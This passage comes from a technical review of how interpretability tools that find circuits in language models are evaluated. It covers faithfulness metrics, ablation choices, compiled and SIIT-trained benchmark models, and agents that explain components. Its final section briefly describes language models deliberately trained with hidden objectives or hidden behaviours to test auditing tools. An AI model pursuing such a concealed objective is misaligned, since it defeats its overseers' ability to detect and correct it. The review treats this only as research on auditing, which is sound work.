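| Edge attribution patching, corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal prompt, so the approximation depends less on any one point. The method in the last row, which came from one of the teams, recalculates edge scores on many resamples of the training prompts and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. It gave some of the best results on IOI but did much worse than the older methods on multiple choice with Llama.

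These numbers look excellent for IOI, but CMD, like AUC, gives little weight to small circuits, because half of the range it covers lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. If a tool's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior at any size up to 2% of the edges and all of it from 5% on, its CMD would be about 0.034. That rounds to the 0.03 that edge attribution patching gets on GPT-2 Small, where 2% of the edges is about 640. So we can't tell from a CMD of 0.03 whether a tool can find a circuit small enough for a person to study.

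The best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small was 2.43, from a method that averages the edge scores of four others. The same method had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores can't describe the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. The method must have chosen different edges for each measure, probably by favouring edges with positive effects for CPR.

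Newer papers report their own comparisons on MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP has the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its tool, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task, using the public test prompts. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. But 1 − CMD adds up to 9.1 out of a possible 12 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. MAttr's average CMD is therefore about 0.92, worse than that of the random circuits in the shared task, although the comparison is loose because these circuits consist of whole components.

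*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a tool that correctly finds components with strong negative effects will include them in its circuit, which will then have low faithfulness and a high CMD. The objection has some force for small circuits, which may include the negative heads but too few of the heads they counteract. It is weaker for larger circuits, since the full model contains the negative heads too.

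Averages over a test set can also hide how a circuit behaves when the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* separates the questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and reports that Llama got 122 wrong out of 586 of the harder ARC questions. An explanation of how Llama answers these questions should also account for its errors, so a circuit that answered those 122 correctly would be unfaithful.

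### High faithfulness with low recovery

Seth and colleagues ran six tools from their CircuitKIT library on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The tools did not rank similarly on recovery and faithfulness, so the two measure different things. To compute the patching score, the researchers moved everything outside the circuit towards its values on a corrupted prompt, and for the ablation score they replaced it with zeros. Both scores are 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the full model on a corrupted prompt. The final column counts how many of 15 reference heads are among each tool's top components.

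| Tool | Patching | Ablation | Reference heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

Edge attribution patching misses six of the 15 reference heads but matches the full model on patching and comes close on ablation. CD-T finds none of the heads but has the best ablation score. EAP-GP, a variant of edge attribution patching, finds the most heads but has the second-lowest ablation score. A researcher who relied on recovery of the reference heads would therefore choose a different method than one who relied on the ablation score.

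Part of this mismatch may arise because the last column covers only each tool's top 15 components, while the causal scores apply to a larger circuit. In an example run of EAP-IG that Seth and colleagues print elsewhere, the circuit has 46 components, so some of the "missing" heads may have been in the circuits that scored well. ACDC's poor results also come partly from forcing its list of edges into a fixed number of components.

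The scores are from a single run of each tool and seem to vary a lot. The example run of EAP-IG had a patching score of 0.970 and an ablation score of 0.332, less than half the 0.698 in the table. Still, the main result fits with the opposite case found by Hanna and colleagues, where a circuit with 90% of the human IOI heads had a faithfulness of zero, so neither measure can replace the other.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

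The main objection to relying on faithfulness in such cases is that, although it tests the model directly, ablation changes the conditions under which the circuit works. Suppose a circuit contains name mover 9.9 but not some earlier heads that feed it. During the test, 9.9 receives part of its input from the John and Mary prompt and part from an unrelated one, a mixture that never occurs when the model runs normally. A circuit may score well because it still works on this mixture, not because it is closer to what the model does.

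Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They ran four tools 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronyms, and made every tool return circuits of the same size as the published one. The tools were ACDC, edge attribution patching, EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges. The team then compared pairs of different circuits from the same tool and task:

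1. Score each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model.
2. Measure its behaviour on 100 other prompts, with resampling ablation, as the share of answers that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, count the share of valid years instead.)
3. Call the circuit with the lower share in step 2 the worse one.
4. Count the pair as *misranked* if the worse circuit has the better faithfulness score in step 1.

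| Tool | Misranked, resampling in step 1 | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked, averages in step 1 | Misranked, zeros in step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin flip would misrank at most half of the pairs, so 24.4% is high. But the losses with resampling are small. Each prompt gets three replacement prompts, so on IOI one changed answer out of 300 shifts the result by 0.33 points. Any difference, however small, makes one circuit count as "worse". The two circuits in many of these pairs are probably about equally good, and some might swap places on another 100 prompts.

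Some cases are less close. In a related experiment, the team built the circuits itself, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of a published circuit with components from outside it. Misranking still occurred, which shows that it doesn't depend on how a tool searches. With resampling in both steps, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs lost at least five points. When zeros replaced resampling in step 1, faithfulness misranked 53% of the Greater-Than pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

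Some misrankings reflect a disagreement about what it means to reproduce the model. Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 0.55 and "Mary" 0.45. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.007 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so the first scores as much more faithful even though it gets the answer wrong. Geng and colleagues count this as a misranking, but the first circuit arguably describes an undecided model better. Two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs from the tools, so switching to either one doesn't solve the problem.

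To test whether the changed inputs cause misranking, the team selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least 0.5 points. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated connections to their normal values in both. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of connections, ten at each of five levels. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

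This is good evidence that the surrounding activations can determine which circuit ranks higher. It's weaker evidence that ablation is usually misleading, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking. Running the same procedure on 100 correctly ranked pairs would be a useful comparison. If it reversed most of those too, that would show that the rankings are fragile, not that restoration corrects them. Restored activations can also supply information that the circuit doesn't compute, so Geng and colleagues use restoration only for diagnosis, not as a new score.

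A deeper limit is that the study uses an ablation test to decide which circuit is "worse". Step 2 uses resampling, so the high rates for zeros partly show that zeros and resampling rank circuits differently. Someone who took zeros as the standard could run the same study and conclude that resampling misranks circuits. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism, so their study can't show which circuit is closer to it.

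The measure of behaviour gives some support to the human analysis of IOI. The published circuit matched the model's answers 99% of the time, while the four tools averaged 86% to 98%. The published Docstring circuit matched them only 34% of the time, and three of the tools did slightly better.

### How much the circuits vary

A tool that returns a different circuit for each sample of prompts can't be right every time, unless the model has several valid circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary between samples. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

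| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average share of answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits with 100 edges each share about 72. Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did, which is odd because resampling is normally used to estimate how much results would vary with new data. The figure of 0.79 may be the better guide.

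The tool's settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of method, replacement value and way of combining scores across prompts. On IOI, the overlap between each circuit and the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. But these circuits had only three to twelve edges, because the procedure stopped as soon as the selected edges formed a path from input to output. They also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the experiment mostly shows that tiny, unfaithful circuits are unstable.

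Seth and colleagues found more stability when they ran EAP-IG on whole components instead of edges. Across six models and two tasks, the average overlap between runs with different seeds ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. A tool may identify the important components fairly consistently even when its list of connections changes. However, stability isn't evidence of correctness, since ACDC would miss half of the OR gate on every run.

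### Judging a tool by its own objective

Intervention avoids the circularity of testing a tool against circuits that helped shape it, but it can be circular in another way. ACDC keeps edges whose removal would raise the KL divergence under resampling. If researchers then evaluate its circuits the same way, a good score mainly shows that the algorithm worked as designed. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers often even use the same prompts to find a circuit and to evaluate it, as they did themselves.

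Testing on new prompts is the easy part of the remedy. Conmy and colleagues used held-out text when they compared tools on induction, where ACDC had a slight lead for circuits of more than 20 edges, and MIB has a private test set. But new prompts show only whether a tool has overfitted to particular sentences. They don't help if the circuit relies on a quirk of the ablation, because the new prompts will have the same quirk.

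The MIB results suggest that tools score better when they find a circuit using the same ablation that is used to test it. All the shared task's scores use activations from corrupted prompts. Edge attribution patching had a lower CMD in all eleven combinations of language model and task when it also used those activations to find the circuit than when it used averages. Corrupted prompts may be the better choice in general, or they may help because the test uses them too. Scoring both versions with averages would help separate these explanations. In the CircuitKIT comparison, the three tools based on edge attribution patching all scored 1.000 when tested with patching, which resembles what they estimate, but between 0.217 and 0.883 when activations were replaced with zeros.

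A fair evaluation needs at least one intervention that the tool didn't optimise for, chosen before anyone sees the results. If a circuit does well on new prompts whether the ablation uses corrupted values, averages or zeros, its score is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method. A circuit that does well with only one of them is harder to judge, because either the circuit or the ablation could be at fault. Zeros, for example, may push the model into a state that it never normally enters.

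## Tests on models with a planted mechanism

Researchers could tell which ablation to trust if they knew a model's mechanism in advance, so some teams have built models with a planted mechanism. They either write the weights directly or train a network under a loss that pushes it to follow a chosen program.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language built around what transformers can do. An MLP layer can implement the RASP operations that work on each token separately, and an attention head can implement those that select certain tokens and average a value over them.

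One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the text x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

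Tracr represents the program as a graph and lists every value that each step can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited. It then translates line 1 into an MLP layer that works as a lookup table, and lines 2 and 3 together into one attention head. The head's query and key weights select tokens, and its value and output weights copy the marks. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the head attends almost equally to every selected token and hardly at all to the rest. At the last position, the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4, and the weighted sum of the marks is 1/2.

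Each transformer layer runs attention before its MLP, but this program needs the MLP first. The compiled model therefore has two layers, and the first layer's attention head and the second layer's MLP do nothing. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for the marks and the answer.

The mechanism in such a model is easy to read, but ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce a model like it. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, while trained models seem to store many variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The proportion model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14.

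A second program, which sorts numbers, shows the risk of this approach. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stored each number's target position as a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. These differences arose even though Lindner and colleagues had trained the compressed model to match both the original's answers and its output at every layer. After even this limited training, the program no longer described the model exactly.

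### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start with an untrained network, assign each step of a compiled program to one of its components, and train it to behave like the program when they swap values inside both. The method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. An *interchange intervention* is the same operation as resampling ablation. Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of M on input b when part V takes the value it has on another input s. With H for the program, N for the network and Π(V) for the component assigned to step V, the IIT loss is

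L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) ),

with the sum running over pairs of inputs.

Suppose b is x, a, c, x and s is a, x, x, c. If the program runs on b but uses the marks from s (0, 1, 1, 0), its answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The network has to give the same four answers when its MLP layer's output on b is replaced by the output on s.

This loss doesn't test the components that have no assigned step, and these can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three parts, only one of them assigned. For example, the assigned part could compute 3x + 2 while the other two contribute x and −x. These cancel, so the network passes every test of the assigned part. But on the input 1, giving the second part its value for the input 4 changes the answer from 5 to 8, so an answer key with only the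 assigned part would be wrong.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for these unassigned parts:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) ),

where y_b is the right answer for b and U is a part with no assigned step. Swapping U should leave the answer alone. A third loss rewards right answers when nothing is swapped.

The original version of SIIT swaps one unassigned part at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that this could miss a pair of spare heads that do the same job, because when one is swapped the other still does it, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. They instead swap each unassigned part with a probability of 50%, so any two are swapped together about a quarter of the time. Gupta's team adopted this change for the 69 models they trained later, but the 16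 models on which they compared tools were trained with the original version.

### Do the unused parts really do nothing?

InterpBench has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified three-step version of the IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection. The networks have up to four heads per layer, more than the programs need, so each has some unused heads that a tool could wrongly report.

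Gupta and colleagues checked their 16 main models by intervening on one unused part at a time and counting how often the output changed. For the two programs with numerical answers, they counted a shift of at least 0.05 as a change. They also replaced all the unused parts at once. The first three numeric columns are for the unused part with the largest effect.

| Program | Value from another input | Average | Zeros | Right answers with all unused parts at their averages |
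|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x so far | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Opening minus closing tokens, as proportions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| The other 14 programs | 4% or less | 4% or less | 11% or less | 63% to 100% |

The first two columns show that SIIT largely worked. In networks trained with IIT alone, several unused parts had much larger effects. But some of the planted circuits do badly on the standard faithfulness test in the last column. When all its unused parts were set to their averages, the proportion model never came within 0.05 of the right answer. It came within 0.25 in 84% of cases, but that is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

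Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a model into an abnormal state. They also accept that the results with zeros may mean the planted circuits are "not entirely true". SIIT allows an unused part to add a constant, which zeros would remove. An average should preserve a constant, though, so the last column suggests that some unused parts still vary with the input, or that the averages mixed positions where the constants differ. Either way, a tool that reported one of these parts might be detecting a real effect.

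Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models that were public at the time and concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five models the most robust, including the proportion model.

### How realistic the networks are

There are two kinds of evidence that SIIT models resemble ordinary ones. The first is the distribution of their weights. For the proportion task, Gupta and colleagues compared one weight matrix with that of a network of the same size trained on the task in the ordinary way. The KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and the ordinary network's was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model.

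The second is how the models respond to a tool. The team ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with averages, and recorded how accuracy changed. Across five tasks, the accuracies of SIIT models correlated with those of ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. In most cases, the circuits were also harder for ACDC to recover in SIIT models than in compiled ones.

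SIIT improves on compiling, but two networks with similar weight histograms can compute in very different ways. The comparison also covers only networks trained on the same small task, so it doesn't show that an SIIT model resembles a language model.

### A ranking of five tools

Gupta and colleagues then ran five tools on the 16 models and calculated an AUC for each tool on each model. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's AUC on a random model is higher than the other tool's AUC on a random model, with ties counting as half.

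| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork Probing, choosing components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork Probing, choosing edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly outperforms the original Subnetwork Probing on these models. Tests against the circuits found by people had not settled which tool was better, because either could score higher depending on the task and the metric. A consistent difference is much easier to detect with 16 known circuits than with three.

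Most of that lead probably comes from ACDC selecting edges, while the original Subnetwork Probing selects components. Counting every edge between the selected components adds wrong edges whenever two important components aren't directly connected. The version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges does nearly as well as ACDC. The significance test seems to have paired the scores by model, because an effect size of 0.54 on 16 models couldn't otherwise give a p-value of 0.03. If so, ACDC's lead over this version is small but fairly consistent.

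Edge attribution patching does worst, although Syed and colleagues found that it recovered the human circuits better than ACDC on average. Gupta's team found that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test. Small gradients alone wouldn't lower an AUC, since scaling all the scores equally doesn't change their order. But if the loss is almost flat around the normal activations, its slope there is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. EAP-IG, which doesn't rely on the slope at a single point, did about as well as ACDC. The method that planted the circuits may therefore have made them unusually hard to find for tools that rely on that slope.

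Training with SIIT may also have made the planted circuits easier for ACDC to find. SIIT counts a part of the model as unused if replacing its value with one from another input doesn't affect the answer, and ACDC normally deletes an edge when the same kind of swap has little effect. Training that used zeros instead might produce a different ranking. The planted circuits don't depend on what people found in GPT-2 Small, but they do depend on the interventions that interpretability researchers prefer.

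### One program, two answer keys

A second lesson from the compiled proportion model concerns the answer key. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC on this model and on one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both keys perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but not when it replaced them with activations from other inputs (resampling), even though the programs were only a few lines long.

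Miller and colleagues traced the problem in the proportion model to the edge from the input to the attention head. The head needs each token's position to select the earlier tokens, and it gets this information directly from the input. The positional information is the same in every text, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and nothing changes. A tool that uses resampling therefore gives this edge an effect of zero, the same as an edge that really is useless.

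Zeros destroy the position information. The compiled head can attend in both directions, so without positions it would attend equally to the whole text. The model also puts a start marker before the text, so x, a, c, x becomes five tokens, two of which are x. The answer would be 2/5 at every position instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the key, which is correct when ablating with zeros. If each pair of connected components counts as one edge, the key has four edges with zeros and three with resampling. A tool that correctly found the three would get a true positive rate of 75% on the four-edge key, and no threshold could raise that rate without also including useless edges. When Miller and colleagues used the key that matches resampling, ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly. They had also changed Subnetwork Probing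 and HISP to score individual edges, so matching the key to the ablation wasn't the only improvement for those two tools.

Miller and colleagues take the case to show that the ablation is part of the task. That is hard to dispute for a tool meant to find what differs between prompts, but the program does use positions, so a full account of the mechanism has to include them. In GPT-2 Small, researchers could argue over whether an edge that matters only under zero ablation is real or a side effect of the zeros. In the compiled model, they can check the edge against the program, and it is real.

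The choice of units causes a similar problem. SIIT determines which head carries out a step but not whether the information passes through the head's query, key or value. Gupta and colleagues therefore merge the three inputs before scoring. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains more models by the same procedure but gives them answer keys with separate edges for each input. These answer keys are more detailed than anything SIIT enforces, so a tool could lose points for correctly reporting a route that the network learned but the answer key omits. The same uncertainty is more extreme for the planted mechanism that Geng and colleagues coded as either 30 or 587 edges.

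### Explaining planted components

Planted mechanisms can also test whether an agent explains components correctly. Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench for this, using 84 of the InterpBench circuits. They traced each of the 163 components to the line of the program it implements, wrote a short description of its role, and gave it one of five labels. In the proportion model, the MLP layer that marks each x is labeled an "indicator" and the head that averages the marks is labeled an "aggregator". Having read the paper on the IOI circuit doesn't directly help an agent identify these roles.

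Their agent, HYVE, receives the list of components and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it then

1. plans an observation, writes code to carry it out, and summarises the result;
2. proposes a role for the component;
3. designs an intervention to test the proposal and runs it;
4. returns to step 2 if the test goes against the proposal, up to a limit of three attempts.

The agent sees the five labels only after it has finished, so they can't steer its hypotheses. It also has to infer what the whole circuit does. The team ran it with four language models:

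| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label for the component | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of description, 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Right overall task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Right overall task, without validation | 65% | 69% | 60% | 24% |
| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests, 0 to 2 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

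The label is the easiest part to get right. "Mapper" is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are harder, and even the best two systems get little more than half the available marks.

Most of the failures came in the validation step. People who reviewed 17 components found that the three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but the tests of those hypotheses were worse. In one case, an MLP layer flagged spam keywords, and part of the agent's hypothesis was that the layer combined information from earlier tokens. The planned test replaced the layer's activations and removed one neuron, but did not check that part. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

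Removing the validation step lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, so most of the score comes from first guesses. Some of the programs are easy to guess from examples. If 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18, the model is probably multiplying each number by the length of the list. This may help explain why Claude Code matched HYVE on the overall task even though it often skipped causal tests. An explanation can match the planted mechanism even if the agent didn't investigate the model.

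HYVE correctly explained eight of the ten components of the Llama-3-8B addition circuit with Claude, six with GPT-5.4, and only one with Gemini. With GPT-5.4, it also got three partly right. Some heads in the circuit produce output that points to the right answer but have little causal effect, and Gemini often treated these heads as causes.

The ranking of the models changed between the two tests. Gemini wrote the best explanations of planted components and the worst explanations of Llama's components, while GPT-5.4 moved up from third place to second. One circuit with ten components is too little to establish a new ranking, but the results give no sign that the ranking from planted circuits carries over. Llama's answer key is also of a different kind, because nobody planted that circuit. Khan's team wrote the reference roles from their own interventions, and one team member, Ziyu Yao, had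 worked on the original analysis.

### Small, clean and selected

The planted circuits are very small. Those in AgenticInterpBench have an average of 1.94 components, and the largest has ten. Many of the programs apply one function, such as a square root or a hyperbolic cosine, to each number separately, which needs only a lookup table. Each network also does only one task. GPT-2 Small uses the same heads for many tasks, so a tool has to separate the mechanism for IOI from everything else those heads do. InterpBench barely tests this ability.

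The planted circuits are also unusually clean. In the planted IOI model, which gives each of the three steps a whole layer, resampling a typical part of the circuit changed the answer about 99% of the time, while resampling a part outside it changed the answer in at most 0.1% of cases. When Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on heads in GPT-2 Small, the average was 2.8% for heads in the published circuit and 0.9% for the others, and some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A tool could therefore identify the planted parts perfectly with a crude threshold that would be useless on GPT-2. Errors in the human circuit may explain part of the weaker separation in GPT-2, but the model also has real redundancy and self-repair, which the strictness loss discourages in the unused parts of planted models.

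Selection is a further problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* started with 30 new programs and kept eight. One took too long to compile, and for 21 the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behaviour. Dropping them was necessary, since their answer keys would have been wrong. But this leaves only models whose programs a small network could easily learn to follow as a person or GPT-4 had written them. If networks trained without a planted mechanism often learn algorithms that people wouldn't think of, as the sorting model did with its positions, these benchmarks will contain few such algorithms.

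Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for trusting a tool. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim is too strong, because edge attribution patching did badly on InterpBench, yet the circuits it found for IOI in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B had some of the better faithfulness scores in the shared task. A failure on a planted circuit is a good reason to look for a bug or a hidden assumption, but sometimes the assumption is in the planted model.

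### Making planted models less artificial

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to plant several circuits in one network. They wrote four programs by hand, including one that checks whether brackets balance and one that removes repeated letters, and trained networks in which two or more of the circuits run through the same MLP layer but share no attention heads. A label at the start of each input shows which task to do. They wanted to produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common in language models and hard to interpret. The researchers ran out of time to test whether any had appeared.

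Their notes show how easily planting a mechanism can go wrong. Random strings of brackets almost never balance, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by labeling every string "unbalanced". Swapping a value between two such strings would rarely change the right answer, so the IIT loss would hardly constrain the network. They therefore had to build a dataset with fixed shares of balanced strings and of each type of failure.

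Models trained with SIIT also raise a problem that better training data wouldn't solve. If a tool for finding features doesn't find the planted ones, either the tool is bad or SIIT didn't plant what its designers intended. Checking the network directly requires intervening on it, which raises all the questions about ablation again. Compiled models mostly avoid this problem because every weight has a known purpose, but they are the least realistic.

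In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which forces neurons to specialise. GPT-4o-mini then described neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a model of equal quality without the limit. The sparse model handles real text, so it is closer to GPT-2 than any model in InterpBench.

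Here the team knows the units but not the algorithms, which is enough to test tools that look for units. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's output from a few of them. Another, the transcoder, predicts the output from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest one that the tool learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The main comparison gave both tools the true number of neurons and the true number active at once, which nobody would know for an ordinary model. However, the transcoder still scored higher when the team changed the number active at once.

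The model has no set of known circuits to check a tool against. For a prompt about a hungry character called Jack, the team found 11 neurons that reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat", and for 14 of 15 further prompts they found similarly faithful circuits with at most 50 neurons. But they found these circuits by zero-ablating neurons and searching, so a tool that returned a different set of neurons might be equally right.

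### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a large language model without planting a mechanism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had other researchers try to identify it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. These models are far more realistic than a network that counts x's, because each is a full language model that can do many other things.

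The answer key for such a model records the behaviour its developers trained into it, but not the components that produce that behaviour, because those formed during ordinary training and nobody has described them. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether a tool helps people discover a behaviour, but not whether a list of heads and edges is correct. An auditor could also find the behaviour just by trying many prompts.
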